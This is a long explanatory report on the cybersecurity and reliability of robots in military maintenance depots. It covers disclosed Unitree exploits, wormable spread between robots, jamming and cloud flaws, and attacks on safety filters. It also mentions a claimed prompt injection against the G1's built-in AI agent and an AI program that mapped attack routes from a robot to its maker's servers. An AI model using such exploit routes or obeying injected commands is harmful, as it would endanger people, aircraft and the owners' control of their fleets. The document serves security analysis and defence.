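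Another two dozen boats would also have drifted if they had used the same link. A second communications network would help if it failed independently of the first. If one network is down 1 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, both should be down at once only 0.05 percent of the time, or about four hours a year. If both use the same antenna mast or power supply, a single failure there could take down both networks.

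A network that works well for one vehicle can still struggle with several. During Navy tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several boats and drones took so much data. The Navy's safety report also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat, so having other equipment did not guarantee a working backup.

Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink's low cost and wide availability outweigh the risk of an outage. That is reasonable for many uses, since a robot with occasional outages is better than one with no long-distance link. But average yearly outage time is a poor guide in a war, because an enemy who can cut the link will do it when the robots are most needed. The supplier can also cut the link. Reuters had earlier reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX,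 switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory.

### Jamming, slow links and captured robots

To jam a radio link, an enemy transmits noise on the same frequencies. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the antennas are alike and both transmitters use the same band, the ratio of noise to signal at the robot is:

J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) × (dₛ / dⱼ)²

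Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and the operator's radio, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the robot. Suppose a 10-watt jammer is 4 km ahead of the robot and the operator's 1-watt radio is 2 km behind it. The noise is then 10 × (2/4)² = 2.5 times as strong as the signal. If the robot walks 1 km towards the jammer, both transmitters are 3 km away and the ratio rises to 10. Robots sent forward in place of soldiers are therefore the most likely to lose contact. Hills and buildings change these figures a great deal.

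Radios can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies. If the operator's radio uses 100 channels in an order the enemy doesn't know, a jammer that covers them all has to divide its power among them, and the ratio of 2.5 falls to 0.025 on each channel. A stronger jammer, or one that can follow the hops, may still succeed. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't jam, though the cable can snag or break.

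Weak links delay software updates even without jamming. A 2-gigabyte update takes about four and a half hours over a steady connection of one megabit a second, so five robots downloading it one after another need more than 22 hours. A small server with the unit could download the update once and pass it on over local radio. Without such a server, robots in the field will often run older software than those in the depot, and the robots closest to the enemy may be the last to get a security fix.

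An enemy who captures a robot may also get the credentials inside it. If every robot uses the same key, the captor can impersonate any of them, and the unit has to replace the key on the whole fleet. Giving each robot its own key is safer, because the server can cancel one without affecting the others. But someone first has to notice the loss, and robots that are out of contact won't receive the cancellation, so they may keep accepting messages from the captured machine.

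Keys that expire limit this problem. A captor can use a 24-hour key for at most a day, but a friendly robot that is jammed for longer than that loses access too. A protected chip can make a key very hard to copy, but it won't necessarily stop the captor from logging in through the robot itself while the robot still has power. The server should therefore give each robot access only to its own jobs and the maps it needs, so that a break-in through one robot doesn't expose the rest of the fleet.

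Depots have a milder version of the same problem. Asylon offers to replace customers' robots quickly when they need repair. Each time a robot leaves, the depot should cancel its credentials, erase its photographs, and check the replacement's software before connecting the replacement to the server.

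## How attackers can take over a robot and reach others

An attacker can break into a robot without capturing it. A radio in the next room or an account on a server in another country may be enough. The usual goal is root access, or full control of a computer's software, including the ability to change or disable its protections. An attacker with root access to a robot's main computer can watch through its cameras, move its joints and change the data it reports.

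The routes in differ mainly in how close the attacker has to get and how far one success can spread.

| Route | What the attacker needs | How far one success could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby radio | A transmitter within range of the robot | That robot, then others nearby with the same flaw |
| Local network | Control of a device on the same network | Robots and servers that accept messages from that device |
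| Maker's cloud | A flaw in the maker's servers, or a stolen account | Every robot those servers manage, at every base |
| Updates | A way to forge or alter new software | Every robot that installs it |
| Suppliers | Control of a company whose software or parts the robot uses | Every customer of that company |
| Insiders | A badge or login that the person already has | Whatever that person can reach |

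Most of the public evidence concerns robots from the Chinese company Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

### UniPwn and robots that infect each other

Many robots use Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to receive a Wi-Fi network's name and password when a new owner sets them up. On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a way to gain root access to Unitree robots through this setup link. It worked on the G1 and H1 humanoids and on the four-legged Go2 and B2. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

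UniPwn combined two weaknesses. The robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who learned the keys could pose as an authorised user of any of them. The software also did not check the setup information it received, so an attacker could hide commands in that information and the robot would run them with root access.

If many robots share a key, any owner who extracts and publishes it compromises it for all of them. Suppose a company sells 20,000 robots with the same key, and each owner independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of extracting and publishing it. The chance that at least one owner does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent.

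Four very different Unitree robots had the same flaw because they share software. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity agency's record of UniPwn, all Unitree models run software derived from one codebase.

Makris and Finisterre also said that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without anyone's help. Security researchers call such a flaw wormable. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so at that point spread between robots was a reasonable inference from the flaw. Makris warned that an intruder could also stop a robot from accepting new software, so the owner couldn't remove the intruder with an ordinary update.

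A worm can outrun the people watching for it. If an infected robot takes five minutes to infect another and always has a fresh one in range, one infected robot becomes 32 in 25 minutes. It dies out if each infected robot passes it to fewer than one other on average. The share of the fleet that has to be immune for this to happen is:

s = 1 − 1/R

Here R is the number of robots that each infected one would reach if none were immune. If R is 4, patching three-quarters of a large fleet would stop the worm from spreading widely, provided each robot is equally likely to come into contact with any other. In the invented five-robot bay, such a worm could spread between the two four-legged robots but not to the drones or the humanoid, assuming those run other makers' software. Buying from several makers therefore limits this kind of spread, but it gives the depot more software to patch and doesn't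 help if the attacker reaches the shared server.

Unitree handled the disclosure badly. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after they had gone public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". By then, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. Makris said that he and Finisterre had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no reply.

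### What a G1 sends to its maker

Alias Robotics has published the most detailed public examination of the G1. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes taking the robot apart, copying its files, analysing its programs and encryption, and recording its network traffic while it ran. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the G1 connected to two servers in China within five seconds of starting up and then sent a report every 300 seconds, without telling the operator.

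They captured ten minutes of this telemetry on 9 September 2025, enough for about two reports. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and gave the battery's voltage and temperature, the torque and temperature of every joint, the robot's orientation, the load on its computers and the services running. An outsider could use such data to work out when a robot was busy and how hard it was working, but not what it was looking at.

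The researchers do not list sound or pictures among the data the G1 transmits. The robot has microphones, a camera and software that could stream from them to the cloud, but the team says its limited inspection could not confirm that it did so. The summary of the longer report, however, lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits. The published evidence better supports the more cautious account.

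Two reports add up to about 9 kilobytes, but the team also measured about 1.03 megabits a second going to one of the servers. At that rate, the G1 would send about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, enough for low-quality video. The higher figure may be a brief peak, or the G1 may have been sending something besides the reports. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a longer capture of the traffic would be useful.

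Eavesdropping would be easier from the G1's local network, where the robot shares sound, video and lidar data without encryption. A device on that network could collect the data just by listening.

### Two more routes to root access

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two further ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, the version Unitree sells for research and teaching. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) treats them as separate routes, although Laflamme used part of the first to demonstrate the second.

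The first attack starts from the local network. A service on the robot did not restrict which files an outside request could reach, and this led to root access on the computer that controls the motors, camera and speaker.

The second attack starts from Bluetooth. The attacker needed that specific robot's key, but anyone with a Unitree account could get it from Unitree's cloud, which didn't check whether the account owned the robot. The attacker could then use a memory error in the Wi-Fi setup software to gain root access.

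Laflamme said he had reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian-language report. He also made one infected G1 attack another, demonstrating the spread that Makris and Finisterre had described. But he tried this on only two robots in a single room. It is still unknown how such a worm would behave in a busy depot, with metal aircraft in the way and robots moving in and out of range.

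Unitree responded better this time, adding the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He confirmed that the check blocks the attack as he demonstrated it. An attacker who already has a robot's key, or who controls the account linked to the robot, could still try the Bluetooth route. The cloud fix also does not close the local network route. Closing it requires new software on the robot itself.

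At the start of September, Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws but hadn't said whether customers could install them. In December, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on the small British news site Modern Robotics & A.I., said that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack. Laflamme had not tested it. Owners should install the new version but not assume that it closes both routes.

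### One server, thousands of robots

Unitree's cloud may have had another weakness besides the missing ownership check Laflamme described. In the summary of a December 2025 talk, published by the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (CCC), another group of researchers claimed they could use a flaw in Unitree's management services to take over any internet-connected G1. A talk summary is weak evidence, but two robot vacuum makers have had similar problems, which they later fixed.

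In February 2026 an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal tried to drive his DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He found that DJI's servers also gave him control of about 6,700 machines belonging to other people, along with their floor plans and live video, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. The servers failed to limit which machines an account could reach, so he gained this access without breaking into anything.

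Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a related fault in Shark's vacuums. The credential inside one vacuum let its holder send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher demonstrated this on two vacuums he owned. In one day he saw about 674,000 more that replied in a way associated with the command feature, but he didn't try to control them.

Central control also made the Shark fault easy to repair. The company changed the permissions on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. A flaw in the robot's own software is slower to fix, because every owner has to install the update.

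### Updates, suppliers and insiders

An update is an attractive route for attackers because robots are designed to accept software changes from it. According to *CVE-2026-1442*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's updates and the robots would accept them as genuine. According to the entry, the problem appeared to affect everything Unitree was then selling.

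The usual protection is a digital signature. The maker signs each update with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who takes the robot apart finds only the public key, which can't be used to create a signature.

Signatures don't stop an attacker who breaks into the supplier and alters an update before it is signed. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence put malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, a company that sells network-management software. About 18,000 customers installed the signed updates, and the attackers used the code to break into a much smaller number of them, including nine US federal agencies. The four-legged robots at Warner Robins combine products from more than one company, and an attacker could get in through any of those companies.

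Insiders may not need a software flaw. A technician who services the robots can copy photographs, install a program or leave a device connected, and the fleet manager will record a normal login. A contractor can also unknowingly bring in malicious software on a laptop that was infected elsewhere. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot had network and USB ports that required no login, so anyone with physical access to the robot could reach its internal network.

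### When every order looks legitimate

An attacker who can only give a robot ordinary jobs may still be able to make it hit something. Many researchers hope to prevent collisions by using a safety filter, which is software that checks each movement before the motors carry it out. If a movement would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, the filter replaces it with the most similar movement that satisfies its rules.

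The rules depend on settings, and settings that suit one job can be wrong for another. A robot moving at speed v that decelerates at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Suppose a simple filter starts braking 0.3 metres from an obstacle and the robot decelerates at 1 m/s². At 0.7 m/s, the robot needs about 0.25 metres and stops in time. At 1 m/s, it needs 0.5 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the filter worked as designed.

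The problem is much harder for a humanoid because each of its many joints can collide with something. The filters also check only the present step, so a filter might steer an arm away from a work stand and into a gap beside the fuselage where the arm has no safe way to move.

In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for an extra task that is harmless by itself but leaves the robot in a position from which it can't safely finish its original task. They tested seven filters in simulation and on a G1 robot, and found successful attacks against all seven. In 35 vulnerable scenarios, the program found 1.86 times as many attacks as a random search, though the figure in the paper's abstract is three times as many.

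These results don't show how likely an ordinary job is to end in a collision, because all 35 scenarios were vulnerable ones. The study also assumes that the attacker can add tasks and doesn't examine how. This is reasonable for a hospital robot that takes requests from patients and visitors, but in a depot the attacker would first need an operator's login or control of the fleet manager. With either, the attack would be hard to spot afterwards, because the log would contain only valid orders.

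A robot that accepts spoken requests may follow orders from people its owner did not intend to give control. The researchers in the CCC talk also claimed to have gained root access to the G1 by using prompt injection on its built-in AI agent. Prompt injection means giving an AI model input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

### How well do surveys cover the danger?

In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) tried to map the whole field of humanoid robot security. They started with 530 papers, kept 89, and found 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They sorted these into seven layers: the physical body, sensors, data processing, communication software, decision-making, applications, and interaction with people. Then they scored how well the defences on three real robots covered the attacks.

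The three robots were the G1 EDU, Pepper (an older robot for talking to the public) and Digit (the humanoid that Warner Robins plans to try). Their scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 percent. The scores are useful for finding a missing type of defence, but they don't measure the share of attackers a robot would resist. One unchecked input can be enough for an attack to succeed, and a list of defences doesn't show whether a programmer forgot to check it.

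Mayoral-Vilches objects that such surveys try to organise knowledge that barely exists. Most of the 89 studies examined a single weakness, such as a lidar sensor that can be fooled, and neither he nor Surve and colleagues knew of a major public attack on a humanoid in the real world. He is right that laboratory papers are a poor guide to what attackers will do. But Surve and colleagues also found that few of the studies followed an attack from one layer of a robot to the next, which is the gap Mayoral-Vilches's own work tries to fill.

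In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a newer database that counts disclosed flaws instead of research papers. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could use 897 of the 1,134 flaws it assessed, or 79 percent, over a network or from nearby. Only 8 required touching the hardware. The group could confirm a fix for 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots, just under half, compared with 90 percent for AI software.

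These percentages cover only published flaws. Hardware flaws are probably undercounted, because finding one may require buying a robot and ruining it, while researchers can look for network flaws from a desk. A maker may also have fixed a flaw without saying so. Even so, a depot shouldn't assume that a published flaw in a robot has a patch.

### What an attacker could want from a maintenance robot

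An attacker's simplest aim is to steal pictures. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, describes the G1 humanoid robot as a mobile collector of audio, video, spatial data and telemetry. A maintenance robot would be at least as useful to a spy, because it has to carry good sensors close to military equipment. One photograph might show an antenna or a repair, while a year of inspection records could show which aircraft can fly, what keeps failing and how quickly the depot fixes it.

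An attacker could also change the results. Deleting a crack from an inspection might put an unsafe aircraft back in the air, although other checks could still catch it. If a depot manually rechecks a random share p of its robot inspections, and the attacker has hidden a defect in k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the depot manually rechecks one in ten inspections at random, and a recheck always finds the defect, it has a 90 percent chance of catching an attacker who alters 22 inspections but only a 10 percent chance of catching one who alters a single inspection. Random checks therefore protect well against widespread tampering but poorly against an attacker targeting one aircraft.

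Adding false defects would be less dangerous but might be easier to get away with, since inspection software already produces false alarms. If an intruder added 20 marks to each of five aircraft and a tester needed half an hour to clear each mark, the depot would lose 50 hours of work in one of its scarcest trades. Discovering the intruder would also cast doubt on earlier inspections. If a depot that inspects two aircraft a week learned that an intruder had had access for 60 days, it could no longer trust about 17 inspections.

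An attacker would not need precise control of a humanoid robot to damage an aircraft, because making the robot fall against it could do enough harm. Stopping the whole fleet of robots might help an enemy even more, especially during a week when the base needs every aircraft.

Finally, an attacker may use the robot to reach more valuable systems. A robot holds credentials for the bay's server, which connects to the maintenance records. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI program on the G1's own computer to look for ways to attack Unitree's servers, and it mapped several possible routes. The servers rejected an anonymous login, and the team chose not to try the credentials it had recovered, so the experiment showed that an attack can be prepared from a robot, but not that it would work. In a depot, how far an attacker could get would depend largely on what the server lets each robot do.

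### From commercial robots to military ones

The Unitree findings don't prove that any particular military robot is vulnerable. The drones, Spot robots and Digit at Warner Robins come from other companies and run other software. The base may also block internet access or change the robots' factory settings, which would close some routes of attack.

The small number of published flaws in robots other than Unitree's G1 is weak evidence that they are safer. A researcher can buy a G1 and take it apart at home, while few outsiders can do the same with a more expensive robot that the maker supplies only to approved customers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison is rough, since it credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets although the same paper criticises its built-in keys, and it gives no data for the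 industry average. Still, it gives buyers little reason to think that Unitree's robots are unusually insecure.

Universal Robots, which makes arms that work beside people in factories, also had a serious flaw in its software. The 2026 flaw let anyone who could reach a certain service over the network run commands with full control of the arm's computer, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*. The service had to be switched on, and company firewalls normally block access from the internet, but an attacker could have reached it through an infected office computer on the same network. Universal Robots has released a fix, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of attackers using the flaw.

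The evidence closest to military maintenance concerns the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. The US Air Force photographed one on a simulated route mission in 2023. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) describes three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. One let someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The others let an attacker join a session unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

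INCIBE reported no fix for these flaws. In October 2025 it had published three other flaws in an earlier version, including a control link with no encryption or authentication, and reported no fix for those either. Neither advisory records a real attack or establishes that military units use the affected versions with the same settings, but an army that owns a Vision 60 has good reason to check whether its robots are affected.

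There is no publicly known case of an attacker compromising a military maintenance robot, but this is only mildly reassuring. Few such robots have been connected to shared servers for long, so attackers have had little opportunity and perhaps little reason to try. An attacker who only copied photographs might also go unnoticed, and an armed force that did notice would probably not disclose it.

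## Malfunctions and unexpected behaviour without an attacker

A robot can skip a job, damage an aircraft or write a false record even when nobody has attacked it. A part may fail, the software may have a bug, a learned control model may be used in conditions unlike those it was trained on, or the robot may carry out an instruction in a way nobody intended.

Suppose the humanoid in the five-robot bay keeps failing to open a panel. The pattern of failures is a clue to the cause.

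| Cause | What the operator usually sees | What makes the problem go away |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hardware, such as a worn gripper | One robot fails, often more and more frequently | Replacing the part |
| Faulty software | Every robot with that version fails in the same circumstances | Correcting the program or going back to an earlier version |
| Learned control model in unfamiliar conditions | The robot fails with an aircraft parked here, in this light, and succeeds elsewhere | Restoring the usual conditions, or training the model on the new ones |
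| Instruction carried out in an unintended way | The robot does the same wrong thing each time and reports success | Rewriting the instruction |

Engineers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, but causes can also combine. In October 2026 Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost its balance as it landed a sideways jump in Hangzhou, and its lower right leg came off at the joint. The leg may have been weak, but the robot's balance control may also have contributed. According to Lebanon24, citing the technology site TechNode, a balance correction made a fraction of a second late can overload the pin in a leg joint. Unitree had not yet explained the accident.

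### The boat that had to keep its distance

The best-documented recent failures of uncrewed military machines happened at sea. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed US Navy boat out of a California harbour when the uncrewed boat started its engine, sped past and capsized the support boat. Another crew pulled the captain out of the water, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

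Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. An operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the safety lock that kept the boat out of its autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible on a short tow line. This would explain why it sped up, slowed down and swerved across the towboat's path. It doesn't explain why the boat then turned back and advanced quickly towards the captain in the water, which Manson says is still unclear.

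The distance rule makes sense in open water, where the testers had planned to switch the software on. Engineers later made the boats display their mode prominently and added a physical button that blocks accidental commands. These changes make another accidental start less likely, but Manson doesn't mention any change to what the software does if it starts under tow.

In a second accident in July, two boats from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea, collided during a Navy test, as Jeans reported for Reuters that August. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, the other hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat appears to continue on its course afterwards.

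A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment, so the explanation rests on one unnamed source, though it fits Manson's account of the June accident. The Pentagon unit that bought the technology then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. Warner Robins will also combine several makers' robots with another company's fleet software, so it needs to test what happens when messages between them arrive late or go missing.

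Software can also disable many machines at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Anduril's Lattice software, but the boats rejected their commands and went idle. The Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the incident. Crews worked until nine the next morning to tow the boats in. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but the idle boats were a potential hazard to other vessels.

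An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that failures of the company's systems were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us the rate. Ten failures in 500 tests, for example, would be a 2 percent failure rate, which is acceptable in a development programme but probably not for a robot working beside an aircraft.

### Humanoids that thrash, kick and fall

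Humanoid accidents attract more attention than the boats did, but their causes are less certain. One of the clearer explanations is for a Unitree H1 nicknamed DeREK, which was filmed thrashing violently while hanging from a support. Its handler, Cix Liv, said his team had run a full-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground, according to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*. The article adds that nobody had independently verified the video and that some people suspected a publicity stunt.

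Liv's explanation is plausible because of how engineers now build these programs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that they train a neural network on many simulations of the robot until it can turn sensor readings into balanced movement. If the simulated robot always had a floor to push against, the network may have no useful response when the real robot moves a leg and meets no resistance. It could keep making larger corrections.

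Another H1 had thrashed in a Chinese factory in May 2025 while tethered by its head. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that the tether might have upset its balance. Knutsson's *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents this as the root cause, citing engineers and robotics experts. It says the balance software treated the pull of the tether as a continuous fall. The two accounts agree, but confirming them would require the robot's logs. Depots should take the possibility seriously, because technicians often hang a humanoid from a hoist to test or repair it.

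In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a test in which it imitated human movement. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) calls this a malfunction. But if the robot was copying a kick someone had just demonstrated, it worked as intended, and the mistake was letting anyone stand within reach.

Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a Spanish-language round-up, attributes most documented cases to software or calibration faults. It gives little evidence for this in its own examples. A G1 dancing for an audience in China turned unexpectedly and hit a child in the face, and the article doesn't say why. The clearest cause in the list is a human mistake at Tesla's factory in Texas, where a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer because someone had left it switched on. (It was an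 industrial robot, not a humanoid.)

These cases became known because someone was hurt or a camera was running. They provide little evidence of how often a robot reaches for the wrong thing without hurting anyone, which is the more common worry with learned control models.

### How pictures and words become movement

Many learned control models for robot arms are vision-language-action models. The software cuts each camera image into small patches and the instruction into pieces of words, then converts them all into lists of numbers. A neural network combines the lists and produces the next movement as numbers. In *Juno* (2026), a paper on one such model, each movement of the physical arm is described by seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. After the arm moves, the cameras take new pictures and the network computes the next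 movement.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write this as:

aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, l)

Here aₜ is the movement at time t, oₜ is what the robot observes, l is the instruction and π is the model. The ~ sign means the model gives each possible movement a probability and draws one at random, so the same observation and instruction can lead to slightly different movements.

Engineers usually train the model, a neural network, on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. Training adjusts the network until its movements resemble those in the recordings, but different networks can match them for different reasons. If an aircraft panel is 1.2 metres to the robot's left in all 500 recordings, a network that finds the panel in the camera image will score as well in training as one that always reaches 1.2 metres to the left. But if someone later parks the aircraft half a metre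 further forward, the second network will miss the panel.

Small mistakes can also grow. If the gripper stops 1 cm too far to the right, the next picture differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next movement may be worse. A human operator would notice and correct the error, but the model can correct it reliably only if its recordings include enough corrections.

### What happens when testers move the soup

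Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, so a model can score well by repeating the actions it was trained on.

Zhou and colleagues changed the scenes and ran three leading models 50 times on each task. Models that had scored over 90 percent often fell to zero when an object was moved. The strongest of the three, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, still scored 38 percent on one set of tasks. When the team removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still put the dressing in the basket. A model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do one after the other.

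*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. On average, moving the camera reduced the success rate by 62 percentage points, starting the arm in a different pose reduced it by 60, and changing the background reduced it by only 23. With a second camera on the arm's wrist, a model called OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60 percent of the time after the main camera moved, compared with 17 percent for a version without the wrist camera.

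According to the paper's summary, models tend to ignore instructions completely. This fits the results for OpenVLA-OFT, which did about as well on one set of tasks when the instruction was blank, and usually went for the original object when told to pick up a different one. But rewording the instructions cut the older OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5 to 26.8 percent, so that model was not ignoring them completely.

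Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) each ran a recent model on Fei and colleagues' test. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) introduced a harder test and ran 17 models on it. This test includes 22 kinds of change made before the job begins and 20 made while it is under way, such as moving an object.

| Model | What changed | Success on unchanged tasks | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
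| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | Camera moved | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | Arm started in a new pose | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed*) | All seven kinds of change | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM (*ΔWAM*) | All seven kinds of change | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| π0.5 (*LIBERO-Pro2.0*) | 22 changes before the job | 93.3% | 66.7% |
| π0.5 (*LIBERO-Pro2.0*) | 20 changes during the job | 93.3% | 73.8% |
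| LingBot-VA (*LIBERO-Pro2.0*) | 20 changes during the job | 98.5% | 81.8% |

Some weaknesses have largely disappeared. NEO-VLA, the model in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), succeeds 94.5 percent of the time after the camera moves. It still has trouble with unfamiliar layouts and new goals, and an aircraft parked in the wrong place is more like those problems than like a moved camera.

Scores also depend on the choice of test. π0.5 scored 85.7 percent on Fei and colleagues' changes, about 19 points more than on the 22 fixed changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. One of those 22 changes affected how the arm executed its commands, and 15 of the 17 models succeeded no more than 5 percent of the time under it. The best model under normal conditions is not always the best when something unexpected happens. FastWAM scored 97.8 percent on unchanged tasks, compared with 93.3 percent for π0.5, but when conditions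 changed during the job it scored 70.1 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for π0.5.

Tests on physical robots are much smaller. *Juno* trained its model on 60 demonstrations and tested it on a real arm. The model succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts against a new background, 14 of 20 when the working height also changed, and 14 of 20 when the object changed as well. The paper concludes that performance remains stable as the changes add up, but 14 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent, so the tests could have missed a fairly large drop.

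### From soup cans to aircraft panels

These scores don't predict how often a robot will fail on an aircraft. A depot has fixed lighting, a flat floor and aircraft of known shape, and it can train a model on its own panels. It can also paint marks on the floor and check the camera's position every morning. Under such controlled conditions, a robot might perform much better than the tests suggest.

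But maintenance work itself is harder. A robot can drop a soup can anywhere in the basket, but it has to fit a fastener into its hole to within a fraction of a millimetre and tighten it with the right force. Simulated household tasks barely test these skills.

These findings are better evidence about the kinds of mistake to expect. In a depot, a robot could reach for a familiar place, ignore part of an instruction or carry on after an object has gone if engineers train its model in the same way. A buyer can test for these mistakes cheaply by moving the aircraft, blocking a camera or asking the robot to open a panel that isn't there.

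The simulator also has the soup's exact position, so it can mark every attempt correctly. In a depot, the robot's own software may be the only check on whether the job succeeded. If that check relies on the same camera and mistaken position, it can mark a failure as a success.

### Why a quiet error can be worse than a fall

If a robot skips a panel, the job still looks finished, so the mistake is harder to notice than a fall. When a humanoid falls against a wing, the operator stops work and mechanics inspect the dent before anyone flies the aircraft. The repair may be expensive, but everyone knows it is needed.

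A wrong part number can stay in the records even longer. Two bolts may be the same size but differ in strength. If the robot fetches the weaker one and the fleet manager records the part number from the order, the record will list a bolt that isn't in the aircraft. If the manufacturer later recalls a batch of the weaker bolts, a search of the records will miss this one.

A tool left in an engine intake can wreck the blades when the engine starts, so maintenance crews count their tools after a job. A robot's detachable gripper is also a tool, and the count is unreliable if the robot's log records only that the robot was commanded to put the gripper away, not whether it did so.

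The chance of a quiet error on one task is:

Q = (1 − s)(1 − d)

A robot's quiet-error rate is the chance that it fails and the failure goes unnoticed before sign-off. This equals (1 − s) × (1 − d), where s is the chance that the robot succeeds and d is the chance that it or someone else notices a failure before sign-off. If a robot succeeds 98 percent of the time but only half its failures are noticed, its quiet-error rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. If another robot succeeds only 90 percent of the time but 99 percent of its failures are noticed, its rate is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 percent.

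Over 40 panels, the robot with the 98 percent success rate would leave at least one quiet error on about 33 percent of aircraft, and the clumsier one on about 4 percent. The clumsier robot would therefore be safer, but it would interrupt the mechanics about four times per aircraft, so it might not save any labour. A supplier who advertises only the success rate leaves out the rate of quiet errors, which matters more for safety.

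### One wrong panel, from robot to flight

In a hypothetical case, a humanoid robot receives an order to open panel 14 on a transport aircraft and photograph the frame behind it. The aircraft stands half a metre out of place. The robot's model directs its arm to where panel 14 would usually be, and the robot opens panel 13, which has the same shape and fasteners. It photographs the clean metal inside, closes the panel and reports that it has finished.

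The fleet manager labels the photographs "panel 14" because that is the number in the order. The image-analysis software correctly finds no corrosion in them. A human inspector sees six sharp photographs of sound metal and accepts them. A certified mechanic stamps the work, and the maintenance record now shows a clean frame behind panel 14.

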